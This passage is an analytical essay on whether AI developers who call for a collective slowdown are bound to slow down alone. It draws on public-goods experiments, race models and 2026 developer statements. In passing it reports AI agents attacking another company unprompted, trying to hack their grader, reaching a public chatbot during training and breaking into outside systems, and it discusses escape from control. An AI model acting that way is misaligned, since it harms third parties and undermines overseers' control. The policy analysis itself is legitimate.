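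This seems to be partly because the generous participants overestimated how much the others would cut back. It made no difference whether the group had voted on the minimum. *Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels* likewise found that a binding minimum worked equally well whether an authority imposed it or the group chose it, though in that study the minimum increased cooperation. A weak rule may therefore do harm when many people already give more than it requires. Almost nobody pays extra tax voluntarily, so a low tax on millionaires would displace few voluntary payments.

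### What a first mover gains and loses

In experiments on leading by example, one player contributes first and the others see the amount before choosing their own. Eisenkopf and Kölpin combined the original data from 14 such studies, all of which picked the leader at random, so unusually generous people could not volunteer for the role. Players gave an average of 38% of their tokens in groups without a leader and 51% in groups with one, where leaders gave 60% and followers 48%. Not every study found an effect, but it was clear in the combined data.

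Followers gave about 0.7 of a token more for each extra token the leader gave. That figure probably overstates the leader's influence a little, because most of the studies ran for 10 or 20 rounds and leaders could also react to what followers had done earlier. If the figure is roughly right, a leader can gain by giving first. In the four-person game, a leader loses 0.6 of a token for each token given. If each of the three followers adds *r* tokens in response, the leader gets 1.2*r* back, which is more than the loss when *r* is above 0.5.

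On average, though, nearly all the benefit goes to the followers. Applied to the four-person game, the percentages above give these results:

| | Tokens given | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Player in a group without a leader | 7.6 | 24.5 |
| Leader | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| Follower | 9.6 | 26.7 |

The leader ends up more than two tokens behind each follower, which is unfair to her, but about where she would have been with no leader. She also loses much less than the lone contributor who ends with 8, because some of the others follow her. Contributions fell over time in groups with and without leaders. The fall was slower in groups with leaders, but that difference depended heavily on one study.

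Going first can also make an advocate more believable. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues examined this in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), using a Connecticut programme in which volunteers encouraged residents of their towns to put solar panels on their homes. Across 58 towns, volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who had not.

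Ambassadors who installed panels may have been better recruiters simply because they were keener. In a draft paper, Kraft-Todd and colleagues checked this by using the fact that some ambassadors' roofs were unsuitable for panels, for instance because of shade. A shaded roof would stop even a keen ambassador from installing panels, but there is little reason to think that shade makes people worse recruiters. When the researchers compared ambassadors by roof suitability, they still found that installing panels had a positive effect on recruitment.

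They then ran online experiments to find out why. When participants read an appeal from an ambassador who had installed solar panels, their willingness to install them averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale, against 3.97 when he had not. In another version, participants also learned what he had said about solar power when he thought he was speaking in confidence. Willingness averaged 4.89 when he believed in solar power but had no panels, and 2.46 when he had panels but didn't believe in them. People apparently cared about the panels mostly as evidence of what he thought, and forgave an ambassador who didn't follow his own advice as long as they were sure he meant it.

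The solar result only partly fits the tax case. The ambassador was asking neighbours to install panels voluntarily when he had not done so himself, which gave them a reason to wonder whether panels were worth having. Buffett was asking for a compulsory tax, not for gifts to the Treasury. People may still judge advocates of laws by their private conduct. A 2019 paper, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, reported such an effect for climate policy.

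### When going first helps

In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model, a leader's gift influences followers only when they expect a moderate number of free riders. The conditional supporters among them then do what the leader does, and one person's gift can decide whether the group cooperates. If followers expect very few free riders, the conditional supporters contribute regardless of what the leader does. If they expect too many, nobody follows, and the leader only loses tokens.

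The size of the group affects how wide that middle range is. With the numbers used earlier, a conditional supporter in a group of four will tolerate up to 12.5% free riders when everyone chooses at once. If a leader gives first, the supporter will tolerate almost 19% among the remaining players, because she knows that one of the other three has given. In a group of 100, the leader's gift raises the limit only from 12.5% to 12.6%. One more contributor would not noticeably reassure anyone among the more than 200,000 households that Buffett wanted to tax.

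A gift can still matter in a large group if it changes people's beliefs about how many others are willing to give, and Eisenkopf and Kölpin note that this effect does not depend on the group's size. But people have to hear about the gift and take it as a sign of what others like the giver would do. They may decide that a billionaire who sends a cheque is merely eccentric. An example also won't move people like the 13 Zurich students who wrote zero in every row. A group with many such people needs a rule that binds them.

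None of the leading-by-example experiments tested whether followers become more likely to vote for such a rule. A first mover would most plausibly help bring one about by persuading people that he means what he says. The solar experiments suggest that going first helps most when an audience doubts the advocate's sincerity and has no better way to check it. Once participants knew what the ambassador privately believed, his having panels raised their average willingness only from 3.60 to 4.00, much less than when they had to guess. Buffett needed to go first less than most advocates, since he was campaigning for a tax that would cost him millions.

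This evidence supports taking a limited step alone much better than it supports stopping entirely alone. The leaders in these experiments gave an average of 60% of their tokens, and in most of the studies they played again in the next round, so they could give less if nobody followed. Someone who has left the game cannot adjust to what the others do.

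## What AI developers have asked for and what they have done alone

Frontier developers were suggesting limits on themselves more than three years before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that the leading developers might collectively agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. Like the critics, OpenAI suggested that developers start before a rule binds them. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could follow.

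### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a stronger promise a few months later. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched each new level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, and the company said it would pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. This promise did not depend on what OpenAI or Google did, but the pause would be temporary, and the circumstances requiring it might never arise. Supporters of such policies hoped that lawmakers would eventually treat these voluntary practices as the minimum for all developers.

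Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

Anthropic's new condition differs slightly from a conditional supporter's. A company with a long lead would lose only part of it by pausing while its rivals carried on, so the condition is about whether Anthropic could pause alone and stay ahead. If all its rivals offered to pause too, Anthropic would have a good reason to join them, but the February condition, as Semafor described it, doesn't mention that case.

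### What Anthropic and its employees asked for in the summer

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that the company had supported state laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, but argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. It proposed that developers of the most capable models test them for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Developers would also show how they had reduced those risks, publish the results, and answer to an agency with the authority to act on them. Such rules need not slow developers down unless a model does badly on a test.

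In the same month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic asked frontier developers to build a way to slow or temporarily pause development together, with each able to verify that the others had done so. They would use it if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the consequences. Within four months, Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause alone with this request for a way to pause jointly. Much of its defence depends on its claim that a pause by one company would mainly shift leadership to another.

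In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter asked for the means to slow down, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down now, and its signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything. The most an employee can do alone is refuse the work or resign, as Jacob Coxon did in September.

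AI Futures Project, which had published its own plan for an international slowdown, used "pacing" to mean controlling when developers, in a given country or internationally, may build AIs above a specified capability level. It thought starting with domestic regulation might be sensible. Amodei used the word more loosely in September, without referring to any particular level.

### Amodei's September essay

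By September, two developments had convinced Amodei that investing in safety was no longer enough unless progress also slowed. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face unprompted, and had tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

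He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and used that time for alignment research.

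Anthropic took only the first step of Amodei's three-step plan on its own. The embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei also asked governments to require the same of Anthropic's rivals. He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They are a sensible first step because conditional supporters need assurance, and rivals can't see how fast Anthropic is training its next model without someone inside to check.

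The other two steps depend on other companies and governments, and he wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". UA.News' overview of the debate, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, explained that the authorities may treat competitors as a cartel if they agree to slow down together, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Rich tax campaigners don't have this difficulty, because they can sign a contract with each other to pay extra tax.

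Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both agreed with Amodei, and Altman also backed access for independent evaluators, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the accord relies on the industry to regulate itself, and President Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

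### OpenAI's pauses

By then, OpenAI had paused some of its work more than once. It paused training of GPT-6 Astra for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

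Incidents prompted these pauses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, linked the September pause to a series of security failures. In one, an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI later presented the pause as an example of the safety decisions it must make without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

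OpenAI presumably did lose time by pausing, but a company whose agents are escaping their training tasks has its own reasons to stop and repair them, even if it thinks pacing is a foolish idea. The pauses show that OpenAI will give up some time when something has gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would slow down when nothing had. Anthropic's pause of some higher-risk training in August raises the same doubt, since its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

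### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November OpenAI proposed a way of deciding when everyone should hold back. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from those before it. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, and the text has *N* tokens, then

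log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (the sum of ln *p* over all the tokens).

A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score 0, so lower scores are better. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists several of the values Pachocki published. The last column converts them into the typical probability that the model gives to the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

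| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. The proposal was somewhat urgent because he thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*. Altman backed the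 proposal.

OpenAI took one step alone by publishing its own figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for doing this despite the real disadvantage to itself and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. He added that Anthropic had said it preferred to measure capabilities directly but hadn't named a specific metric.

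OpenAI did not bind itself to a limit, and could hardly have done so, because Pachocki had not said what the first limit should be or when it should begin. Neither his post nor TechCrunch's report mentioned any other developer agreeing to one.

The choice of measure also affects who would have to stop first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose OpenAI's model reads a passage as 100 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.76, a total of 76. A rival model that predicts the passage equally well but reads it as 130 tokens has the same total, so it averages 0.58 per token. A limit of 0.68 on the raw figures would stop the rival and let OpenAI continue. Developers could correct for this, and Pachocki's mention of other measurements allows for this, but outsiders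 can't yet check OpenAI's figures because they come from tests on its internal code.

A perplexity limit could also miss much of what makes models more capable. Mowshowitz noticed on OpenAI's graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although almost three years separated them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict progress more now, unless the graph's shape is partly an artefact of the measurements, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspected.

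### The essay of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into five principles for American law and said what Anthropic was already doing to follow them. The first would require developers to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model inside the company and before selling it, and to report serious incidents publicly (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Under the second, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. The other three cover embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

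Anthropic has gone part of the way alone on the last three:

| | Proposed for every frontier developer | What Anthropic does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | access like an employee's, required by law | evaluators have begun work |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency decides | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | no training or deployment past set capability levels without matching safeguards | pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks |

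Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that they needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had caused the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

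This is close to what the abandoned pledge had described. Anthropic judged that its safeguards weren't good enough for the next model and held the model back, nine months after it had stopped promising to do so. It was also unlikely to have much of a lead over its American rivals, by Amodei's account of the race. If so, the company did more in November than its February policy required. It can also end the delay more easily than it could have under the pledge, because it no longer has a general promise to keep. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

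During the pause, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to alignment, safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees are following. It has also begun training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, though, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up for some of the delay. A few readers wondered whether Anthropic would have paused around then anyway.

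METR, a research organisation that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. But if the speed held, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of a year as it used to make in 92, so even with the delay it would progress much faster than it did in 2025.

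### Fourteen days and ninety

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei explains that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. At one end, companies have used models for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. At the other, a future model might build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to reach that extreme, and he suggests a waiting period to prevent it. For a fixed time after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Safety work would have limited exemptions.

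During the wait, researchers can continue capabilities research with the previous model, but they have less time to benefit from the newest one. Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, researchers can use the newest model for capabilities research for 106 of those days, or 88% of the time. A 60-day wait would reduce that to 50%, and a 90-day wait to 25%. If new models come out more often, the same wait takes up a larger share of the time between them.

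Anthropic's 14-day delay is between about a sixth and a quarter of the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require of everyone. These figures allow a more exact comparison with the tax case than was possible in September, when critics complained that nobody had said how much slower the companies should go. If Anthropic's fair share is the wait its own rule would require, it falls short by 46 to 76 days for each new frontier model. By Brennan and Freiman's figures, Bernie Sanders gave a little under a quarter of his fair share. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), so Anthropic may come closer to its share.

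Olle Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop outright, harshly criticized the 14-day wait. He supposed that six more generations of models remain before AI escapes human control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Six waits would then add up to 84 days. On the same generous assumptions, six waits of 60 to 90 days would give 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. So by Amodei's own standard, the longer wait could matter a good deal, and the 14-day wait is a trial of the method.

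### OpenAI's principles, a few hours later

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They cite the danger of losing control as a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Their first principle is that the industry should set such limits and relax them as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They argued that even a system that does what people want might escape human control if nobody could understand it. Their second principle is that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

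This resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but Amodei asked Congress for an agency with licensed auditors and the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI also proposed no number of days, so nobody can work out how far its present conduct falls short of its own rule. It is therefore harder to show that OpenAI is inconsistent than that Anthropic is, but only because OpenAI has said less about what it wants.

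OpenAI gives the same kind of reason for wanting common standards as a conditional supporter of higher taxes would. It said the standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without disadvantaging the companies that take more precautions. It promised to keep publishing its perplexity figures for the time being.

### Asking for a stop and asking for a slower pace

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would still apply if every developer in the world agreed to stop. So he is not waiting for others to join a stop, and Anthropic does not break a rule he wants for everyone when it keeps training models.

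Häggström thinks Amodei should want a stop. He compares him to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. If AI is that dangerous, Amodei's proposal is a bad one, and Anthropic would be acting badly even if it followed the proposal fully. But that is a disagreement about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. If Anthropic slows down as Amodei says every developer should, he isn't a hypocrite for not stopping.

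The line between slowing and stopping is less sharp than Amodei's wording suggests. Under his fifth principle, a company with inadequate safeguards could not train a model beyond a certain capability, which for that company would amount to a pause. Pachocki's limits would halt everyone at the same point until monitoring improved, and indefinitely if it never did. Anthropic had asked in June for a way to pause together in an emergency. The developers therefore support stopping in some circumstances, but they object to an immediate stop that would apply however good the safeguards were.

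A few of the developers' statements are not conditional on what other developers do. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. In September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system unless its developers could make a strong case that it would remain under human control.

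Altman's standard is the most demanding of these because it applies to each training run and OpenAI can meet it whatever its rivals do. If the company trains a model without a strong case for control, it can't use its rivals' conduct as an excuse, just as a man who says that nobody should drive drunk can't justify doing it himself because others do.

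## Which of the tax advocate's defences AI developers can use

Altman's standard for training runs doesn't depend on what his rivals do, but most of what the developers ask for is a collective rule. They can therefore start with the defence that Buffett's supporters used, that wanting everyone to do something together doesn't commit anyone to doing it alone. That holds whether the rule taxes millionaires or makes developers wait before they use a new model to improve later ones.

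This defence doesn't excuse everything, though. Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that dealing with AI's risks will take voluntary action by companies as well as "actions taken by governments that bind everyone", so by his own account companies have work to do before the law requires it.

The defence also covers only what a developer wants everyone to do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumed that he would not. If Amodei indeed would not, he needs the defence only to explain why Anthropic waits 14 days when it wants the law to require at least 60.

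### One company among a handful

"My share is too small to matter" is a weaker defence for AI developers. Buffett's household was one of 236,883 making more than $1 million, and his extra tax would have been about 0.1% of what the Buffett rule raised. Karpf counts only "a handful" of companies in the AI race. Five developers signed the White House accord, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. If restraint were divided equally among two to five developers, Anthropic's share would be between a fifth and a half.

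But the effect of one company's restraint depends on its position in the race. A given payment raises tax revenue by the same amount whoever makes it, whereas the AI frontier is set by whichever company is furthest ahead. Suppose company A is three months ahead of B, and B is one month ahead of C. If A stops, the frontier stays where it is for three months, until B reaches it. If B stops instead, the frontier slows only to the extent that A feels less hurried. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the leader stopped, the direct effect would be a delay of a few months. Several companies would have to slow down to gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

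This calculation leaves out how much the companies learn from each other. In a 2025 forum argument about Anthropic, one participant pointed out that many people had been tinkering with ways to train models to reason at length, but that the industry invested heavily in the idea only after OpenAI released o1, a model that showed it worked. If leaders show everyone else where to invest, then a leader that stops also delays its followers. The same participant guessed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could add five to ten years of delay if all three stopped. Three millionaires who paid extra tax could not have a comparable effect on the federal deficit.

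So a frontier developer can't claim that its choice is too small to matter, though it can use a different defence, that somebody else would soon take its place.

### Who gains when a company holds back

If Buffett sends the Treasury $5 million, the other millionaires keep their money and gain about a cent and a half each from the smaller national debt. They can't use his gift to undo the good it does. A frontier developer that stops, however, gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, hire its engineers and perhaps take the lead. The Irish Times (2026) reported that Anthropic accepted in June that one company could pause more easily than several, but said the main effect would be to change who leads. Anthropic also warned that a poorly coordinated slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going.

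Some invented numbers show what this argument needs. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if the company stays in the race. If the company stops and this slows the whole race, the risk falls to 17%. If it stops and a less careful rival takes its place, the risk rises to 22%. Let *p* be the chance that stopping slows the race. The risk after stopping is then

17*p* + 22(1 − *p*) = 22 − 5*p* per cent,

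which is below 20% only when *p* is more than 40%. If the company thinks that there is a one-in-four chance of slowing the race, stopping would raise the risk to 20.75%, and a company that cared only about preventing catastrophe would carry on.

The answer changes a good deal with the numbers:

| Assumption | Risk if the race slows | Risk if a rival takes over | Chance of slowing the race needed |
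|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 17% | 22% | 40% |
| The rival is only slightly less careful | 17% | 20.5% | 14% |
| The rival is much less careful | 17% | 25% | 62.5% |
| A slower race helps only a little | 19% | 22% | 67% |

If the rival is just as careful as the company, the required chance falls to zero. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much worse the rival is, and the developers have said little about that. For Amodei, the worst successor would be an authoritarian state. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed with him that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought he had asserted the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked what the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination.

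People who want Anthropic to stop also question whether an American rival would be worse. One argued on a forum that no company wants to lose control of its own AI, so any leader will make AI safe if that is easy, and if it is nearly impossible, it hardly matters which company loses control. That seems right at the two extremes, but between them a careful company might succeed where a careless one fails. Anthropic has to believe it is in that middle situation.

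Each developer can also believe that it is more careful than whoever would replace it, but they can't all be right. The argument fails for the least careful company in the race, because whoever took its place would be more careful.

The argument is also a much stronger defence of refusing to stop than of refusing to do more short of stopping. A company that leaves the race gives up its whole lead, but one that is three months ahead can delay a model by six weeks and still be ahead.

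### What a simple model of the race predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care competing teams would take if each looked after its own interests. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

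A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same *s* and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. On the other hand, it had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and its AI would now be *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The team is content to leave its safety level alone when the gain equals the loss:

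*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* set to 1, the formula gives these risks:

| Number of teams | Risk at maximum enmity (*e* = 1) | Risk at half that enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |

The percentages follow from arbitrary settings and aren't forecasts, but the comparisons between them are more useful. If one of five bitter rivals had never entered the race, the risk would be five points lower. Halving the enmity among all five would lower it by 20 points, more than removing two teams would. This favours the developers' view that coordination reduces risk more than one company's absence, though that absence still helps.

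In another version, every team knows how capable the others are. The most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so it cuts more corners as its lead shrinks. This resembles Anthropic's February policy, under which the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

If the leader in that version drops out, the runner-up becomes the leader, and its caution depends on its own lead over the team in third place. Because every capability was equally likely, that gap is on average as large as the gap between the old leader and the runner-up. So if there were at least three teams to begin with, the leader's departure doesn't change the average risk. Anthropic can conclude from this that somebody else would step in, but not that the successor would be less careful, because the teams in the model all want the same things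 and differ only in capability. Anyone who thinks Anthropic's rivals are more reckless by character needs evidence from their conduct.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face last July, when nobody had won the race. Each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down in response to another. The formula predicts what self-interested teams will do, but that doesn't excuse them for doing it. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reach agreements to avoid this outcome.

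"Racing to the Precipice" also found, surprisingly, that more information generally makes the race more dangerous. With five bitter rivals and *μ* at 1, the risk of disaster is 80% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 83% when every team's capability is public. OpenAI's perplexity figures show rivals how close the race is, so publishing them could do slight harm if no agreement followed. But secrecy makes it hard for rivals to trust each other enough to agree.

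*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a newer two-player model that distinguishes cases the older one treats as the same. In Trust, both players would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other won't. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The replacement argument is strongest in Subversion, where a promise from the laggard would be worthless. In Trust, each player only needs assurance that the other will pause. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September plan within 48 hours. If they meant it, the American companies are closer to Trust, and their fear of each other is a reason to sign an agreement rather than keep racing indefinitely.

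### Would anyone follow?

After Anthropic's June statement, members of a forum debated whether a pause by the company would slow the race. One writer proposed that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders check that it had done so, and ask the other companies to join in. He thought this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since Altman and Hassabis had said they would stop if others did, and that slower developers were unlikely to catch up much in three months. As a precedent, he cited Anthropic's decision in the spring to hold back its Mythos model, after which the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute.

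Critics replied that Anthropic could make such an announcement only once, and that doing so was very unlikely to set off a global pause. They argued that if the company kept gaining customers, it could use its position to influence governments and other developers. One commenter thought a pause would work better later, when more researchers elsewhere were worried. Another objection was that holding back Mythos had impressed people because the danger was specific and easy to understand, and that nobody would be impressed if Anthropic paused over vague fears and then resumed without having learned much.

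In a separate discussion, someone imagined Anthropic pausing and five influential countries promptly signing a joint statement. Most of those who replied found this far-fetched, and one offered a version he considered more plausible. In his version, Anthropic finds that its best model has dangerous goals and that none of its monitoring works. It spends half of a two-month lead on repairs that fail. It then shows its evidence to the British government's AI institute and to the other developers, which have seen similar problems in their own models. Its chief executive waits until after that to ask Congress to make everyone stop.

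The two sides seem to disagree mainly about *p*. In the invented example, someone who puts it at 10% should expect a stop to raise the risk from 20% to 21.5%, while someone who puts it at 60% should expect the risk to fall to 19%. But the later story suggests that Anthropic can raise *p* by gathering evidence, sharing it, and finding out beforehand who else would stop. One participant suggested a private button for chief executives to press if they were worried enough to discuss a pause. The system would put them in touch only if at least two had pressed it, so nobody would have to go first. A developer that cites a low *p* but does nothing to raise it has a much weaker excuse than one that has tried.

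A three-month pause also gives rivals less time to take advantage than leaving the race for good would, so the bad outcome is less severe, as in the table's second row. The critics' best arguments were against an early and poorly explained pause, and they don't show that a short pause would do much harm.

### The race to the top

Cohen's strongest excuse for a rich egalitarian was that her wealth gives her influence she can use to promote equality. Anthropic makes a similar case for staying at the frontier. Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top", meaning that a company shows responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. Anthropic publishes safety methods that competitors can adopt and shares its risk analyses to help the public oversee the industry.

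Recruitment is his most concrete example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz liked this but worried that candidates might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

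Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators gives this theory some support. After Anthropic made the commitment alone in September, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Mowshowitz, though, neither company has given evaluators quite the employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

Anthropic gains influence through an activity that may itself do damage, unlike the egalitarian's dinners with the police commissioner. Amodei admits this, writing that a company has more influence on the others when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

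That footnote weakens the case for leading. Let *B*(*x*) be the reduction in risk that Anthropic achieves through its influence when it holds position *x*, and let *A*(*x*) be the risk it adds by speeding everyone up. It should choose the position that makes

*B*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)

as large as possible. Suppose that as leader it removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 1.5. As a close second it removes 1.6 and adds 0.6. These numbers are invented too, but on them the company does net good in either position and twice as much good in second place. To justify leading, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration, and he offers no estimate of either.

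His own examples mostly support staying near the front. A company needs strong models to do useful research on their dangers, and good engineers won't be impressed by a failing company's scruples, but neither requires the company to be first. Mowshowitz made the same point. He also objected that Anthropic's example induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to "the top", and he considers "the top" woefully inadequate anyway.

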